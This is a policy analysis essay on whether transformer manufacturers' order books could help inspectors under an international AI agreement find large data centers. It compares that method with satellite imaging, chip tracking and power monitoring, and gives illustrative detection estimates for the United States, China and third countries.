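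*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an earlier overview by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), lists the analysis of energy, customs and financial data among the methods a country could use without the suspect's permission. An agency could steal grid data or measure the grid with its own devices. As a precedent, the overview mentions economists who compared China's energy use with its reported growth. Its main example for customs data is a surge in chip imports, but the same method could cover transformers. An owner could try to evade these methods by building the data center inside a power plant, buying through shell companies, or using domestically made chips.

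*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that would require monitoring of any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Its supply-chain tracking relies on sales records from chip and server companies. Its power monitoring relies on satellite images, which can show the transmission lines that a large site needs, and on inspections of sites that use suspiciously large amounts of power. Inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter, for example, to check that none has become a data center. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful to a government searching its own territory, and they do not count on it for clusters of 1,000.

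Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in eight proposals, including these four, into 34 categories. Five of the eight proposals include monitoring of power consumption, but none of the categories is for electrical suppliers. They mention sales records as a way to locate sites but don't specify whose. There appears to be no published estimate of how many AI sites transformer orders would reveal.

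Newer research on power mostly concerns sites that inspectors already know about. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), for instance, models a meter on a data center's supply. During training, chips alternate about once a second between calculating and communicating, which leaves a regular pattern in their power draw. Such a meter could help inspectors tell training from other work once they have found the supply cable.

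### What four kinds of observer could obtain

The public cannot see order books and has to rely on utility filings, permits, import manifests, road notices, company announcements and commercial satellite images. These sources still reveal a lot in the United States. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes finding that many even though no public list exists and developers often use obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. But journalists and researchers cannot force anyone to explain an order, and they have much less information in countries that publish fewer records.

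A government looking for sites on its own territory can compel domestic manufacturers, utilities, customs officers and road authorities to provide records. It can match an order to a connection request and then send an inspector to the address. Imported equipment is harder to trace because a foreign head office may refuse to answer, but the importer and customs still have records of the delivery.

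An intelligence service could get order books without permission by recruiting an employee of a manufacturer or breaking into the company's computers. One success at a large maker could expose orders for hundreds of sites. Such a service is also the only one of these observers that could read Chinese order books against Beijing's wishes. However, showing its evidence to other countries might reveal how the service got it, and a rival could dismiss the accusation as invented.

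An international inspectorate can see whatever its agreement allows. Companies and governments may be more willing to share commercial secrets with it than with a rival's intelligence agency. But Baker and colleagues note that it would lack the intelligence capabilities of a major country, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies. An inspectorate might also have to work from samples. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could spot-check chip sales instead of reading all the records, and transformer makers would probably prefer the same. A small sample could expose a manufacturer that routinely falsifies its records, but it would probably miss the three transformers of a single undeclared cluster.

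### An illustrative estimate

A rough estimate of how many large AI sites the order books would reveal needs three numbers:

share revealed = share of sites that need a new high-voltage transformer × share of those that buy from a maker who discloses × share of those orders that the observer can trace to a site

If these shares are 70, 60 and 50 percent, the observer would trace about one site in five (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21). These figures are guesses, and they apply only to sites of about 100 MW or more, since smaller ones may have no high-voltage transformer.

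The table repeats the calculation for ordinary commercial sites in three places. The observer is an inspectorate that can read the order books of most makers outside China but not those of any Chinese company.

| Site | Needs a new transformer | Maker discloses | Order traceable | Share revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General example | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| United States | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
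| Third country that buys from several exporters | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| China | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.007 |

Most large US data center sites probably need new transformers, although some developers reuse substations or generate their own power. Most of these transformers come from makers outside China. Well over a hundred companies can build a 60 MVA unit, so the estimate allows for regional companies that the inspectorate has not covered, as well as for some Chinese purchases. Public filings and road permits help an observer trace orders, but shell companies and utilities' bulk purchases make this harder.

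The third country has fewer old substations to reuse, and customs officers see every imported unit. But China may supply more than half of its transformers, as it does in Latin America. If the country bought everything from disclosing makers in South Korea, Turkey and Europe, the share revealed would rise from 22 to 54 percent. Which exporters a country buys from therefore matters more than how many exporters there are.

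The 2 percent figure for China allows for occasional orders at foreign companies' plants. Even if every Chinese site needed a new transformer and the inspectorate could trace every order it saw, it would find only 2 percent of the sites. If Beijing made all its manufacturers disclose their orders, and 90 percent of orders then appeared in honest records, the estimate would rise to 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 32 percent.

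The American result ranges from 14 percent, with pessimistic shares of 60, 60 and 40 percent, to 68 percent, with optimistic shares of 90, 95 and 80 percent. Tracing an order to a site does not prove that the site houses AI chips, and false alarms would greatly outnumber undeclared clusters.

### Why the estimate is too high for a hidden site

The general example describes what happens to 100 owners who are not trying to hide:

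- 30 need no new high-voltage transformer.
- 28 need one but buy it from a maker who does not disclose.
- 21 buy from a maker who discloses, but the observer cannot trace the order.
- 21 leave an order that the observer can trace.

So 79 of the 100 already escape notice by accident. An owner who wants to hide does not have to invent a trick, only copy one of the 79. In mathematical terms, the estimate is an average over all the ways of getting power, weighted by how often developers use them:

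average chance = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here, w is the share of owners who use a given method and v is the chance that the method reveals the site. An owner who knows these chances can choose the method with the smallest v, which may be close to zero. This is especially easy for a government, which can have a state utility place the order or can take over a smelter's substation.

Two things could limit this advantage. The least visible method may provide too little capacity or take too long, so an owner who wants 1,000 MW within a year has fewer choices than one who wants 100 MW within three. The owner may also not know which manufacturers' orders the observer can see. If an intelligence service has secretly gained access to several Chinese manufacturers, an order that seems safe could reveal the site. An observer who wants to catch hidden clusters would therefore keep its list of sources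 secret, which is hard to do under a public treaty.

Splitting a cluster among several sites can make it easier or harder to detect. If five sites each needed a traceable kind of order and each had an independent 21 percent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.79⁵, or 69 percent. But the owner can also make each site small enough to run on medium voltage, and then none of them would show up in the order books for large transformers.

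### Satellite images, site catalogs and chip records

Satellites can find much smaller sites. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think cooling equipment explains the difference. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, and they stand out on small buildings. A 10 MW data center may cover just 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower.

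The sample was small, and the sites' owners had not deliberately hidden them. Even so, 10 MW is a tenth of the size at which a site might start to appear in the order books for large transformers. Satellites can also photograph sites in China without Beijing's permission. The images can often show the substation, so an analyst may learn from them what a manufacturer refuses to disclose. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Chinese substations are often indoors, but their cables still come out of the building.

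On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI, a small research group, estimated that its catalog of large sites covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. It built the catalog without access to any order books. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15 percent came from older data and counted chips instead of capacity.

Order books could help locate data centers missing from the catalog. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States, and Epoch AI expects to miss many below 100 MW. Amazon's standard buildings can be hard to identify because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI also often cannot tell who uses a site, and a transformer maker could rarely help with that. The 46 percent figure, like the estimate for order books, mostly describes sites whose owners had little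 reason to hide them.

Chip records are a better starting point than either. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for focusing on computing hardware partly because frontier AI cannot do without it and large amounts of it are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The chip supply chain is also far more concentrated than transformer manufacturing. Koopmanschap and Barten list one maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines (ASML), one company that makes almost all advanced processors (TSMC), and three that make the high-speed memory AI chips need. AI chips also have little use outside AI, whereas a 60 MVA transformer can supply a town instead of a data center.

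Public evidence already links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data (78 percent) to the companies that own them. For new clusters, the first factor in the estimate is also close to one, since every cluster needs chips. But knowing who owns the chips doesn't show where they are. Smuggling leaves another gap, because Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably been smuggled into China.

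### What an order adds

An order can give earlier warning than a satellite image, though less often than the long waits suggest. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch AI's database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation. Suppose a transformer takes 128 weeks to arrive, the American average in mid-2025, and reaches the site three months before it opens. The buyer then placed the order about 2.7 years before the opening:

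| Construction time | Time from order to delivery | Which appears first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 128 weeks | the order, by about 8 months |
| 3.6 years | 128 weeks | the construction site, by about 11 months |
| 2 years | 14 months | the construction site, by about 7 months |

An early order is also of limited use if the buyer has reserved a production slot without giving an address yet. It still shows more commitment than a press release, because the buyer usually must pay a deposit.

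The transformers' rating is a useful but imprecise guide to the site's capacity. Three identical 60 MVA units can supply 114 MW if one is a spare and 171 MW if none is, a difference of 50 percent. Epoch AI often estimates capacity by counting and measuring cooling fans, and its estimates usually have a similar margin of error. An order is therefore not clearly better than a good image of a finished site, but it is more useful before the cooling equipment arrives, when an image shows only cleared land or an empty building.

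The most reliable use of manufacturers' order books is probably to confirm other estimates independently. Epoch AI had six sources for the capacity of the Abilene campus, with figures from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. The transformer contracts would have been a good way to check that figure. An order can also contradict what a company has declared. If a company claims that a building is a warehouse, a delivery of 180 MVA of transformers gives inspectors good reason to visit.

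Combining methods also reduces the number of missed sites. Suppose an observer can find 90 percent of ordinary American sites with satellite images and 38 percent with order books. If the two methods' errors are independent, an observer using both would miss 0.10 × 0.62, or about 6 percent, instead of the 10 percent missed with satellite images alone. In China, adding order books would make almost no difference. The errors are also not independent if an owner can defeat both methods with the same decision. For example, a converted smelter may need no new transformers and already looks like a large industrial site from above, although its new cooling equipment could still reveal it.

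### The case for manufacturers' records

Order books may be most valuable for finding sites built before an agreement. An owner may have had no reason to hide a transformer purchase three years ago and cannot change how it made that purchase, although it can choose a less visible way to get power next year. Scher and colleagues would use chip sellers' records from the previous few years to find such sites. On the day an agreement took effect, inspectors could ask transformer makers for a similar list of past deliveries and check whether each one led to a declared data center or another known customer. Unlike many proposed chip-based methods, this one needs no new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors can control all newly made chips, they need to search for hidden sites only once, at the start.

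However, the history depends on complete and accurate records. A government that expects an agreement can hide a site before it signs, and one that controls its manufacturers can alter old orders. Even accurate records leave out later sales of used transformers and substations. The search would also be large, because it would have to include the many makers of smaller units. It would work best for finding private companies' sites in countries with honest record-keeping, but governments there have other ways to find the same sites.

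### The case against relying on them

The main objection is that order books would reveal almost nothing about China, whose data centers are harder to study by other means. They would reveal more about the United States, which already publishes a great deal about its own. Disclosure could make this imbalance worse, because buyers who value secrecy could move to makers that do not report, much as Russian buyers turned to Chinese suppliers after Western companies left. Chips come from fewer suppliers, and satellites require nobody's cooperation. An inspectorate with a limited budget might learn more from tracking chips or using satellite images than from negotiating access to dozens of transformer companies.

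But an agreement between the United States and China could require Chinese makers to take part too. In the illustrative estimate, their participation raises the share of ordinary Chinese sites that inspectors could trace from under 1 percent to 32 percent. The Chinese government could still order a manufacturer to forge its records, but the sales staff, engineers and haulers who handled the transformers would know the records were false. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that documents in financial audits are harder to forge when whistleblower programs protect people who could expose the forgery.

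Order books can also show whether untraced AI chips are gathered at one site or spread across many, which chip records leave open. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million AI chips may remain unaccounted for after further tracing. If these were all H100s at one site, the computing equipment alone would need about 1,300 to 1,500 MW, and the owner would struggle to get that much power without new large transformers or a big power plant. If the same chips were split into groups of 5,000, they would fill 200 sites, each small enough to run on an ordinary medium-voltage supply.
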